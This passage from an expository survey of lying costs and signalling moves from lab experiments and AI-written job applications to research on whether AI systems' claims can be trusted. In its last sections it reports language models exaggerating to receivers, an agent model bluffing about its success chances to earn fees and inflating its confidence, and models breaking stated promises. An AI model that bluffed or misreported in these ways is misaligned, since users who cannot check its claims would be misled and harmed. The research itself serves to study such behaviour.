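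Senders relied mainly on words, and at a bias of 1 they burned hardly any money. As the bias rose, senders with high types began to burn money to back up claims they could not raise any further, but they burned far less than they needed to reveal their exact types. Only high types gained from burning money. Burning money made claims more credible, and rightly so, because senders who burned more exaggerated less.

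The messages looked much like those in Kartik's equilibrium. Low types exaggerated moderately, high types clustered at 10, and receivers discounted the claims. In the last 20 rounds, the correlation between the message and the receiver's action was 0.94 at a bias of 1, 0.82 at a bias of 2 and 0.45 at a bias of 4.

De Haan and colleagues fitted several equilibrium models to these rounds, and Kartik's fit best, with an estimated lying cost of 0.23 at a bias of 1. With that bias, a receiver can learn from cheap talk at most whether the type is above or below 3, whereas in the fitted model the receiver learns the exact type whenever it is below about 6.

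At the two larger biases, the estimated lying cost fell to about 0.15. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to lie to someone whose interests are further from their own. The drop could also come from the model's assumption that the cost of lying rises with the square of the lie. Senders tell bigger lies when the bias is larger, so if the true cost rises more slowly than the square, the estimate will be lower at larger biases. The cost is also hard to measure at a bias of 4. On this scale, claims in the model stop conveying information when the bias reaches 10(k + 1/4), where k is the lying cost, and this threshold is exactly 4 when k is 0.15.

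These comparisons were all between equilibrium models, so they do not rule out limited reasoning. They also do not rule out senders who have no objection to lying but think that about one receiver in five is credulous, since such senders would exaggerate by a similar amount. In later rounds, senders exaggerated slightly more and receivers discounted their claims more, as one would expect if people were learning to reason further ahead. But after 25 rounds, senders with a bias of 1 still conveyed significantly more information than cheap talk allows. The evidence was weaker at a bias of 2, and there was no clear difference at 4.

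### Lying to keep someone else from getting ahead

In the Crawford–Sobel model, a sender with no bias has no reason to lie. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* that people lie anyway if the truth would leave the other person richer than they are.

In their game, an object is either black or white. Each player is randomly assigned a colour and wants the object only if it matches. The sender knows all the colours. The receiver knows only their own assigned colour, hears a message about the object's colour and chooses a high, medium or low bid. The receiver does best with a high bid if they want the object and a low bid if they don't. A sender who also wants the object is better off if the receiver bids low. A sender who doesn't want it earns the same whatever the receiver bids, but will earn less than a well-informed receiver.

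As in earlier experiments, some senders told the truth when lying would have benefited them. But senders with nothing to gain from deception also deceived remarkably often. Cabrales and colleagues had separately measured participants' attitudes to inequality and, for most participants, their reluctance to lie. Senders who deceived for no gain tended to have shown envy or little concern for others in the inequality test.

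The separate test matters because a purely selfish sender might also lie when lying and telling the truth earn the same amount. In one equilibrium of the game, senders in this position do lie in some cases. When Cabrales and colleagues classified individuals by the preferences that best explained their choices, about 40% acted on both a concern about inequality and a dislike of lying. Another 30% behaved like the selfish players of standard theory, and the rest fell into other categories.

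Deception was significantly less common in a comparison game where the two players' interests never conflicted, so senders seem to have reacted to the rivalry as well as to the unequal payoffs. Cabrales and colleagues give the example of someone who hears of an investment that would suit a coworker competing with them for a promotion. Even if they have no use for the investment themselves, they might not want the coworker to succeed.

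Cabrales and colleagues also cite Erat and Gneezy's finding that some people refuse to tell a lie that would benefit both sides. Disappointment and envy can't easily explain that refusal, so it is some of the best evidence for a direct cost of lying. Together, the two studies show that honesty depends on more than the monetary conflict of interest, since people can lie when there is no such conflict and can refuse to tell a lie that would harm nobody.

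### Changing only the words

In cheap-talk theory, swapping one message for another makes no difference as long as both sides know about the swap. But if people dislike making false statements, it should matter a great deal whether a message can be literally false. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested this in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* by changing only the wording of the choices.

The experiment had 159 participants in 14 sessions at Texas A&M University. Two thirds were workers, and in every round the computer randomly made each worker a beginner or an expert. The others were staffers, who made no decisions and earned more when the workers' reports matched the truth. In one version, a worker typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". In another, the worker typed "Option A" or "Option B", with the same effect on everyone's pay.

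| Wording of the choices | Beginners who chose the truthful action | Workers who chose "expert" or its equivalent in all ten paid rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Option A" or "Option B" | 20% | 67% |
| "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert" | 65% | 17% |

The staffer's average pay rose by $0.90 from $3.27, and the two workers together lost about a dollar. Brown and colleagues also ran both versions with a third option, which in the explicit wording was "I decline to state". The added option made it slightly riskier for a beginner to claim to be an expert, because that claim paid $2 less if the other worker declined. The extra risk had little effect by itself, but the explicit wording again cut beginners' false claims by almost 30 percentage points.

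The result is hard to explain by limited reasoning about how a receiver will interpret a message, because there was no receiver to interpret it. Fixed rules determined pay from the reports, and the screen showed the consequences of each combination. The harm to the staffer was the same under both wordings, so simple concern for the victim is also an unlikely explanation.

However, the experiment does not show that workers were strongly reluctant to lie. A beginner's report did not affect that beginner's own pay. Claiming to be an expert added $2 to the other worker's pay and took $2 from the staffer, so workers gained from false claims only if their partners made them too. Even slight discomfort about lying could be enough to make a beginner tell the truth. The explicit wording also made the truthful answer the obvious one, and a beginner with no personal stake may simply have given the answer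 that seemed expected.

### The shape of the cost

Kartik's smooth cost function, in which tiny lies cost almost nothing and each further step costs more than the last, fits the average behaviour in de Haan and colleagues' game well, but it fits individuals in the simpler experiments less well. Many people there don't lie at all, even slightly, and the most common lie is to claim the maximum. A better description would have a fixed cost for telling any lie, close to zero for some people and prohibitive for others, and a further loss that depends on how suspicious the claim looks.

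Moderate exaggeration in communication games is compatible with a cost of lying that rises with the size of the lie, but a sender with no dislike of lying may also exaggerate only moderately. A participant reporting a die roll wants to report the highest number, whereas a sender who thinks the receiver may be credulous has a reason to hold back, because a receiver who believes a large exaggeration may go further than the sender wants.

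None of these experiments rules out a cost of lying that also rises with the size of the lie. Gibson and colleagues' finding that people differ in how much money it takes to get them to lie is consistent with such a cost. In the die-roll experiments, a bigger lie usually earns more money as well, so the effect of the lie's size is hard to separate from the effect of temptation.

The difference matters to clients because the markdown in Kartik's model works only if all analysts face the same cost. If fixed costs vary from person to person, some analysts report the exact truth while others inflate. A rating of 0.67 might then come from a scrupulous analyst rating shares worth 0.67 or an unscrupulous one rating shares worth 0.3. No single markdown is right for both, so even a client who knew exactly how common each kind of analyst is would pay too little for some shares and too much for others.

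### Whether small stakes are a guide to large ones

Most of these experiments offered students a few dollars for a lie, so the results may not hold at higher stakes. In the pooled die-roll studies, people were about as honest when the maximum payment was $50 as when it was a few cents. But in Gneezy's experiment, where the lie hurt another person, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 increased the share of liars from 17% to 52%. The share of dictators who chose selfishly also rose, from 42% to 90%, so part of the increase in lying reflects a greater willingness to take the money rather than a weaker objection to lying.

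We can't infer much from either result about an analyst whose bonus depends on a rating. A person who would not lie for $50 would presumably lie for some larger sum, and a fixed dislike of lying, like a fixed fine, matters less as the stakes grow. The finding that stakes hardly matter below $50 could mean that most people would either lie for almost nothing or refuse until offered far more than $50, but it doesn't show how many would still refuse at $50,000.

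Laboratory lies are also unusually clear-cut. A participant who rolled a two and reports a five knows that the report is false. Valuing a company's shares takes judgement, so an analyst who wants them to be worth more can come to believe that they are. Cabrales and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Gneezy and others in which advisers persuaded themselves that a recommendation serving their own interests was best for the client. A dislike of lying deters only statements that the speaker believes to be false, so people who have persuaded themselves in this way feel no discomfort about the claim.

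## When faking is cheaper for some senders, or becomes cheaper for all

A receiver can't correct for exaggeration by applying a single discount to every claim when analysts differ in how much they dislike lying. The same problem arises when some senders gain more from a false claim, or can produce one more easily, and the receiver can't tell which senders these are. A high claim may then come from a high type or from a skilled faker.

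### Investors who don't know what the manager wants

Fischer and Verrecchia modelled this problem for company reports in 2000, and Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out their model step by step. In a simple version, a manager knows that the company is worth v and reports v + b, where b is the exaggeration. If investors then pay P, the manager's payoff is

xP − (c/2)b²

The lying cost is c, and x is how much the manager cares about the price. Investors know how x varies among managers, but not the x of the manager whose report they are reading.

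Suppose that each extra unit in the report raises the price by β. The manager exaggerates until the gain from one more unit, βx, equals the extra cost, cb, so b = βx/c. If every manager had the same x, investors could subtract the exaggeration exactly, as clients do when claims have no upper limit. When x varies, they can subtract only the average exaggeration, and the differences between managers remain in the reports as noise. If worth and x are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, investors' best estimate rises with the report at the rate

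β = 1/(1 + β²/c²)

At c = 1, β is about 0.68. Suppose x averages 1 and a company reports 2. The company may be worth 2 and have a manager who doesn't care about the price, be worth 1.32 and have a manager who cares an average amount, or be worth 0.64 and have a manager who cares twice that much. Investors pay 0.90 in all three cases.

| Lying cost c | Average exaggeration | Share of the variance in worth that reports reveal | Share of the variance in x that reports reveal |
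|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 20% | 80% |

In this model, as lying gets cheaper, reports carry less information about companies and more about their managers, who care about the truth only because misreporting is costly. In Bertomeu's model, cheaper lying instead helps the client, because the analyst wants the price to stay near the true value and uses the extra freedom to correct errors.

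Uncertainty about motives also changes who benefits from lying. If investors knew that x was 1, a manager facing a lying cost of c = 1 would lose 0.5 on an exaggeration that fooled nobody. When x varies as in the table, managers with an x above 2 gain from being able to misreport, because they exaggerate by much more than investors subtract. The few with a negative x, who want a lower price, also gain, while those with an x between 0 and 2 lose. Rules that make managers publish how they are paid could therefore make their profit reports more informative without making lying more costly.

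### Why higher stakes make claims less informative

Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied the problem more generally in *Muddled Information*. In their model, each sender has a natural action, which they would take if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. A student's natural action might be the test score they would get without coaching, and their gaming ability might depend on whether they can afford a tutor.

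In Spence's model, productive workers can separate themselves from less productive ones because education always costs them less. A test score can't separate students this way, because a weak student with a good tutor may gain ten points more easily than a strong student without one. The students with any given high score will therefore include both kinds.

Raising the stakes makes this worse. In the example above, doubling what every manager gains from a higher price has the same effect as halving the lying cost, so the share of the variance in worth that investors can learn from reports falls from 68% to 50%. Every manager exaggerates more. Investors can subtract the average increase, but the gap in exaggeration between keen and indifferent managers also widens. Investors respond by giving reports less weight, which reduces the loss of information but doesn't eliminate it. A receiver who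 wanted to learn about gaming ability instead would learn more at higher stakes.

A signal can therefore become less useful to its existing audience when a new audience starts using it. Suppose that only lenders use a credit score, and that it explains 68% of the variance in what they want to know. Landlords then start using the score to learn the same thing. If the landlords' decisions matter as much to borrowers as the lenders' do, borrowers have more reason to game the score, and it explains only 50% of the variance for both audiences.

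### Committing to give the data less weight

A receiver who can commit to a rule in advance can do better. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers a receiver who multiplies the observed score by a fixed weight, β, and adds a constant. A sender with natural action η and gaming ability γ responds with a score of η + mβγ, where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate.

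Suppose a college wants to estimate students' natural scores, where m = 1 and the two traits are independent, each with a variance of 1. If nobody gamed the test, the right weight would be 1. But once the college announces that weight, students game the test so much that the best weight for the scores they produce is 0.5. If the college switches to 0.5, gaming falls and the best weight becomes 0.8. Further adjustments settle at 0.68, where the weight is right for the scores it produces. This is the equilibrium in the table above, but it isn't the best weight for the college.

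| Weight on the score | Error due to gaming | Error due to misusing the scores | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the college's use of the scores, because 0.68 was the best weight for the scores as they stood. But even a slight cut reduces gaming, which makes the scores more accurate. Counting both effects, the best weight is 0.59.

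The college has to commit to this rule because it will be tempted to break it. Once students have responded to a weight of 0.59, the scores are accurate enough to justify a weight of 0.74. If students expected the college to raise the weight, they would game the test more, and the weight would return to 0.68.

The gain here is modest, and when the two traits are independent, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the equilibrium weight. The gain can be much larger when the worst types are the best at gaming, such as sellers of shoddy products who buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, the equilibrium is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while commitment brings the receiver close to full information.

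The argument also applies only when the receiver has market power. Google can decide how much its rankings depend on features that websites manipulate, and websites will adapt. One college among hundreds has little effect on how much students prepare for a test, so if it gave scores less weight, it would only lose information about its own applicants. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that more competition among colleges could make admissions less accurate.

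The advice reverses if the receiver values gaming ability enough. A college might, because students who are good at preparing for tests may also do well at college. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the college wants to measure, it should respond to scores more strongly than in equilibrium. The same can be true if the college wants students to study harder for its own sake.

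### What happened when AI began writing job applications

Generative AI lowers the cost of a good job application for everyone, but that alone need not destroy the signal. If education became half as costly for all workers in Spence's model, the productive ones would need twice as much of it to stand out, at the same total cost. A signal weakens when the relative difference in cost between good and bad senders shrinks.

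Two studies looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave freelancers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a proposal for a given job with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs. They had a language model rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and used click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the application. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete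 the job.

Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took more effort were less tailored.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. It measures tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. About 65% of freelancers with access to the AI tool tried it, and it wrote 17% of all letters after its launch.

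Because only some freelancers had access, Cui and colleagues could compare how the two groups' letters changed. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Freelancers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, while those who had been one standard deviation better than average at tailoring gained about half as much from access as the average freelancer. Access also seemed to make a callback, or contact from the employer, about 5% more likely, but this result did not hold up under checks on the comparison between the groups.

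The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. More tailored letters lost some of their advantage at every level of tailoring, so the decline was not simply because most letters were now good enough. The decline was 51% among employers who had hired on the site in the three months before the launch and 29% among those who had not.

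Freelancers who did not use the tool suffered too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers may have recognised some of the letters written with the tool, but they also became more doubtful about the others. Some of those others may also have been AI-written, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the site launched its tool.

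GPT-4 also makes the 52% harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues could estimate how access changed letters by comparing freelancers with and without it, assuming GPT-4's effects had settled within a month. But the fall in the value of tailoring affected the whole market, so they could only compare before and after. That comparison is good evidence that tailoring lost much of its value as AI writing spread, but weaker evidence of how much of the loss this one tool caused.

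### A weaker signal and worse hiring are different findings

An employer who pays less attention to written proposals may still hire the same people if other information leads to the same choice. To estimate who would lose work, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which abler freelancers find it easier to write tailored proposals. They fitted it to data from before language models, then simulated the same market without written proposals, where freelancers competed only on price and visible traits such as reputation.

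In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the share of jobs filled fell by 1.5%. Freelancers were 4% worse off overall, even though they no longer had to spend time writing. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

This result depends on two estimates. Visible traits explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers in the simulation had little other information about it. More able freelancers also tended to have higher costs of doing the work, so they were hired less often when competition shifted to price. If they had had the lowest costs, price competition would still have led employers to hire them.

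In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no visible change over the first five months in wages or in the shares of jobs that employers filled and freelancers completed. Employers relied more on reputation, and its link with callbacks grew by 22%. This is some evidence against large immediate harm, but it doesn't refute the simulation. The simulation removed letters completely, whereas real letters still carried some weight, and a 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to see in weekly figures. The share of jobs completed is also a weak measure of how good the work was. If reputation is a poor guide to ability, relying on it more would not restore the lost information, and it would make it harder for newcomers to find their first job.

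Two field experiments on cover letters, reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most. The improved letters did not bring more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, letters written without the tool lost value, perhaps because employers there could not tell which letters those were.

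Applicants may also be able to show effort in new ways, such as by editing an AI draft. More than three quarters of the AI-written letters on Freelancer.com went out within a minute of the click. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers who spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average of 0.44%. But freelancers probably spend more time on jobs that suit them, so the extra editing may not have caused the difference.

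### How AI help can raise the cost of an honest signal

Galdin suggests that employers could use live tests, or hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest (*What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Tuck School of Business, Dartmouth College). *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a market with two kinds of evidence: letters, which AI can help write, and supervised work trials, where it can't help.

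Suppose applicants are either able or weak, and an employer cannot see who has used AI. Being recognised as able is worth 1. For letters written by hand, each unit of quality beyond a basic letter costs a weak applicant 2 and an able applicant 1. With no AI and no trials, able applicants write letters of quality 0.5, at a cost of 0.5 each. Matching that quality would cost a weak applicant 1, which is all they would gain from being taken for able, so weak applicants don't try.

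Now suppose competing companies sell an AI tool at cost. Each unit of quality takes 0.5 of computing, plus editing effort of 0.1 from a weak applicant or 0.05 from an able one, for a total of 0.6 or 0.55. A weak applicant could copy the old letter for 0.3, so able applicants have to raise the quality to 1.67, which costs them 0.92. The employer still identifies everyone correctly, but able applicants spend almost twice as much as before, even though each unit of quality costs much less.

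Spending rises because the ratio of able applicants' costs to weak applicants' costs goes from one half to more than nine tenths. If the tool had halved both groups' costs, able applicants would still spend 0.5. The conclusion that society is worse off also depends on Vaccari's assumptions that letters are useful only as signals and that writing them doesn't improve anyone's ability. AI help raises welfare if it saves more effort than the extra signalling uses up, after allowing for development costs and any loss of accuracy.

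Vaccari assumes that AI saves weak applicants more effort than able ones, which fits the evidence from Freelancer.com, where the applicants who wrote the most generic letters improved the most. The evidence shows less sign of able applicants competing to write ever better letters, since most people who used the tool submitted its draft almost unchanged. This behavior is closer to Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which written signals disappear and applicants save the effort.

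### How more verification can reduce information

Vaccari shows that longer work trials can leave the employer knowing less when a single company supplies applicants with AI, even though applicants can't use AI to fake the trials themselves. This happens because trials change which applicants are most profitable for the AI company to serve.

Suppose that 70% of applicants are able and that the company has only an older tool, which requires editing effort of 0.6 per unit from weak applicants and 0.45 from able ones. Developing the better tool described above would cost the company 0.19 per applicant in the market. Vaccari's model then gives the following profits, also per applicant.

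| The company's plan | What the employer learns | Profit with no trial | Profit with a short trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the better tool and sell it to able applicants | everyone's ability | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Sell the older tool to weak applicants | nothing | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the short trial, providing the most evidence possible would cost a weak applicant 0.2 and an able one less than 0.1. Able applicants can now prove part of their ability in the trial, so they need less help with their letters. Sales of the better tool fall too low to justify developing it, and the company sells the older tool to weak applicants instead.

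The employer then learns nothing because the company can charge a fee of 0.35 for unlimited use. Everyone submits a letter of quality 0.25 and does as much as possible in the trial. Weak applicants use the tool, while able ones write by hand. An able applicant can't stand out with a slightly better letter, because weak applicants who have paid the fee could match each improvement for less than it costs to write by hand. To stand out, the able applicant would need a letter of quality above 1.67, which would cost more than 0.85 extra. Being recognized as able would raise the employer's assessment by only 0.3 above the average that everyone already gets.

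A long enough trial solves the problem, because once the trial alone would cost a weak applicant at least 1, nobody gains by imitating able applicants, whatever the company sells. The danger is a trial long enough to reduce able applicants' demand for AI help but too short to deter imitation.

The result also depends on how Vaccari chooses between equilibria. When several survive the test of beliefs, Vaccari selects the one that applicants prefer, so everyone submits the same application whenever that is possible. If two companies already had the same tool, competition would drive the fee to zero and the price of use down to the cost of computing, and applications would again reveal everyone's ability. But a second company that expects those prices has no reason to pay for developing a tool, so the first may remain the only supplier.

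## Whether the claims of AI systems can be trusted

AI systems also make claims. A coding agent tells a programmer that it can fix a bug, a shopping assistant recommends a camera, and a chatbot says how sure it is of an answer. The person who hears the claim often can't check it, and the company that runs the system may earn more if the person accepts it. The system is in much the same position as the analyst, but it is less obvious what penalty it would face for a false claim, because a language model can't be fined and has no salary to lose.

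### What could take the place of a lying cost

Developers can train a model to be honest. If the model then rarely makes false statements, even when they would help it achieve the goal in its instructions, it behaves as if lying were costly. This disposition makes the model's claims credible only if it carries over from training to new situations. Users also have to know how strong the disposition is, or they can't tell how much to discount a claim.

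A developer could also penalise lies during training by running a lie detector on the model's answers and giving a lower reward to those it flags. This resembles a fine, but a taxpayer weighs a fine before filing a return, while a training penalty changes the model so that it produces fewer answers like the ones that lost reward. The penalty no longer applies once training ends. The result depends heavily on the detector, because training also strengthens any lie that earns a reward and escapes detection.

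Users who catch a system making false claims can stop using it. This makes the system's claims more credible only if users can discover the falsehoods and losing users affects what the system does. A model answering one user usually has no information about future sales, but the developer does, so a bad reputation probably works mainly by giving the developer a reason to train a more honest model.

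One view is that a model responds to the costs of lying as the senders in the theory do, by making whichever claim best serves its goal after allowing for the risks. The other is that it follows habits formed in training, so the payoffs in a prompt matter only if they trigger one of those habits. Neither view implies that models are honest, since a model could exaggerate out of habit as well as to serve a goal.

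### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. They told each model the true type, the bias and the payoffs, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. They varied the bias from 0 to 0.12 and drew 200 types from between 0 and 1. One version of the prompt was neutral, another instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. They logged 39,569 calls, including later additions to the experiment.

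Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, all newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The pooled results exclude Llama because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

Every model reported the true type t exactly when it had no bias, and the models reported t + b when they had a bias of b. At b = 0.01, for example, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of t + b. A receiver who knows this can subtract b and recover the type almost exactly. The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most that any cheap-talk equilibrium allows. A score of 1 means that the receiver can always tell which twentieth of the range the type is in.

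| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

People exaggerate more than these models did. At their smallest bias, de Haan and colleagues estimated a lying cost that implies exaggeration of up to about four times the bias. However, their participants could learn from earlier rounds, whereas the models sent each message without feedback.

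### Whether the models were lying

When claims have no upper limit, a sender with bias b and lying cost k exaggerates by b/k, so a sender with k = 1 would add exactly b to its type t. But t + b is also the action the sender wants the receiver to take, and the prompts did not say that the message had to state the type. If a model with type 0.30 and a bias of 0.12 sends "0.42", it may be misreporting its type or asking for the action it prefers.

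An experiment could separate these explanations by telling the sender how the receiver will interpret its claim. If the receiver subtracts s from every claim, the sender's best exaggeration is (s + b)/(1 + k).

| Receiver subtracts | Sender with k = 1 adds | Sender with no lying cost adds | Sender that always names its preferred action adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | b/2 | b | b |
| b | b | 2b | b |
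| 3b | 2b | 4b | b |

The existing results favour the simpler explanation that the models named their preferred action. Stressing honesty in the prompt made almost no difference. If a model had been trained to avoid false statements and treated its number as a statement about the type, it should have inflated the number less when the prompt called for accuracy.

The other clue comes from the bottom of the scale, where a sender with a lying cost has little reason to exaggerate. With k = 1 and b = 0.12, a sender of type 0.01 would exaggerate by only about 0.04. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that a constant offset of b fitted the reports, but a line fitted to all 200 types could easily miss smaller offsets among the lowest few.

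Lack of ability does not fully explain the models' failure to play the equilibrium. When the prompt stated how many intervals the best equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four older models almost never did. The formula for the intervals is standard, so the successful models may have remembered it rather than worked it out.

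To check whether the models were just following instructions, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave them an interval count that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and named an interval from the true equilibrium. The other models almost never did.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the receiver, a statistical program, to each model's messages afterwards, so it subtracted whatever the model habitually added. With such a receiver, a sender loses less by revealing everything than by using the equilibrium intervals. Telling the models the correct number of intervals raised their losses in 29 of 32 cases. The experiment therefore shows that the models were informative when vagueness would have hurt them, but it doesn't show what they would do if vagueness helped them.

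### When a confident claim earns a fee

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that can gain by misleading the user. The user pays the agent a fee of 0.1 for each task she delegates, whether or not it succeeds. A completed task is worth 1 to her, and she can do it herself at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating gains her an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. She should therefore delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

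Only the agent knows whether a task is easy, and it reports its chance of success as either 85% or 15%. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of tasks are easy for it) or less able (only 20% are). They interact for two rounds. If she doesn't delegate the task in a round, she doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded.

Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium. Suppose the user expects it. She takes a claimed 85% chance of success as proof that the task is easy. If the agent fails, she blames bad luck, because easy tasks sometimes fail too. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. Strategic agents will do so, which makes the user's expectation wrong.

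How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. If the user would trust it again after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff earns the current fee but loses the next one 85% of the time. Write δ for the weight the agent gives to the current round, leaving 1 − δ for the next. Bluffing on every hard task is then worthwhile if

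δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

which means a δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, but becoming even more patient doesn't make it bluff less. The user forgives failures more often instead, much as the employer in the earlier example responded to a higher lying cost by accepting more claims.

### How often one model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The prompt included the model's true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and δ, with 20 trials for each kind of task. The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

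The AI system bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the cases with the highest δ where a strategic agent should always bluff, it did so 72% of the time. One reason seems to be that it underestimated the user's willingness to delegate. In cases where she was certain to delegate after a high claim, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. Its choices were mostly consistent with its own estimates. When it expected one claim to have a higher payoff than the other, it chose that claim 95% of the time.

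The model also misreported when it had to judge its own ability. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it got 73% right and reported an average confidence of 82% when asked outside the game. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 to 19 percentage points. Its confidence also became a weaker guide to which answers were right. On average, it was 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 14 points higher inside it.

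### What bluffing costs the user

The table shows how much a user who believes every claim gains over two rounds, compared with doing all the tasks herself. The figures are based on gpt-oss-120b's bluffing rate in the first round and on the assumption that strategic agents always claim 85% in the second, when they have no reputation left to protect.

| Agent | Both rounds if honest | First round with bluffing | Second round with bluffing | Both rounds with bluffing |
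|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Less able | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

If all agents are strategic, a user benefits from using them only if at least 64% are capable. Averaging over a range of user beliefs, and including some honest agents, Arghal and colleagues estimate that bluffing removes 68% of what the user would gain from honest agents.

Scepticism recovers only 29% of this loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest. At the measured bluffing rate, for instance, only about 30% of a less able agent's high claims refer to easy tasks. The agent would succeed at 36% of the tasks for which it claims an 85% chance of success, below the 60% needed to justify delegating. A user who knows this will do every task herself, which avoids the failures but also loses the benefit of delegating the easy tasks.

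Records from many users could reveal bluffing that two tasks can't. At the same bluffing rate, an able agent's high claims would come true 76% of the time instead of 85%, a difference that could be detected over roughly a hundred delegated tasks. A website that pooled the outcomes could then penalise miscalibration, as in Guo and Shmaya's model.

### Why the two experiments differ

When senders in the Crawford–Sobel experiment had a bias, almost every number they sent misstated the true type. They sent false numbers more often than gpt-oss-120b did, but their messages were far more useful because the receiver could correct for a constant exaggeration. When gpt-oss-120b reports 85% for a hard task, the receiver cannot distinguish that task from an easy one.

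Bluffing is especially damaging when only two reports are possible, but that only partly explains why the model's reports became less informative in the game. The same happened on the mathematics questions, where the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1.

The payoffs also differ. A sender in the Crawford–Sobel game has a reason to limit its exaggeration if the receiver might be credulous, but the agent in the Confidence Game does not, because it earns the same fee however poor its chances of success are.

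The prompts may matter just as much. Arghal and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b that it was a strategic agent, that such agents need not report the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. Its behaviour shows how well it played an assigned role, but is weak evidence of how often it would bluff without one. The instruction to maximise payoff is probably not the main cause of this behaviour by itself, since a similar instruction hardly affected the models in the Crawford–Sobel game.

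The wording of the prompt also affected the bluffing rate, which ranged from 56% to 86% across the five versions Arghal and colleagues compared. The main results come from the version with the least bluffing, in which the model had to write down the payoffs it expected before choosing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-120b, so some of the difference could also come from the choice of model.

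### Promises about future actions

A claim about what an AI system will do is harder to classify than a claim about a fact. Breaking a promise makes the earlier statement false, but that statement was a lie only if the speaker didn't intend to keep the promise.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, in six single-round games. Players announced an action and then privately chose what to do. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

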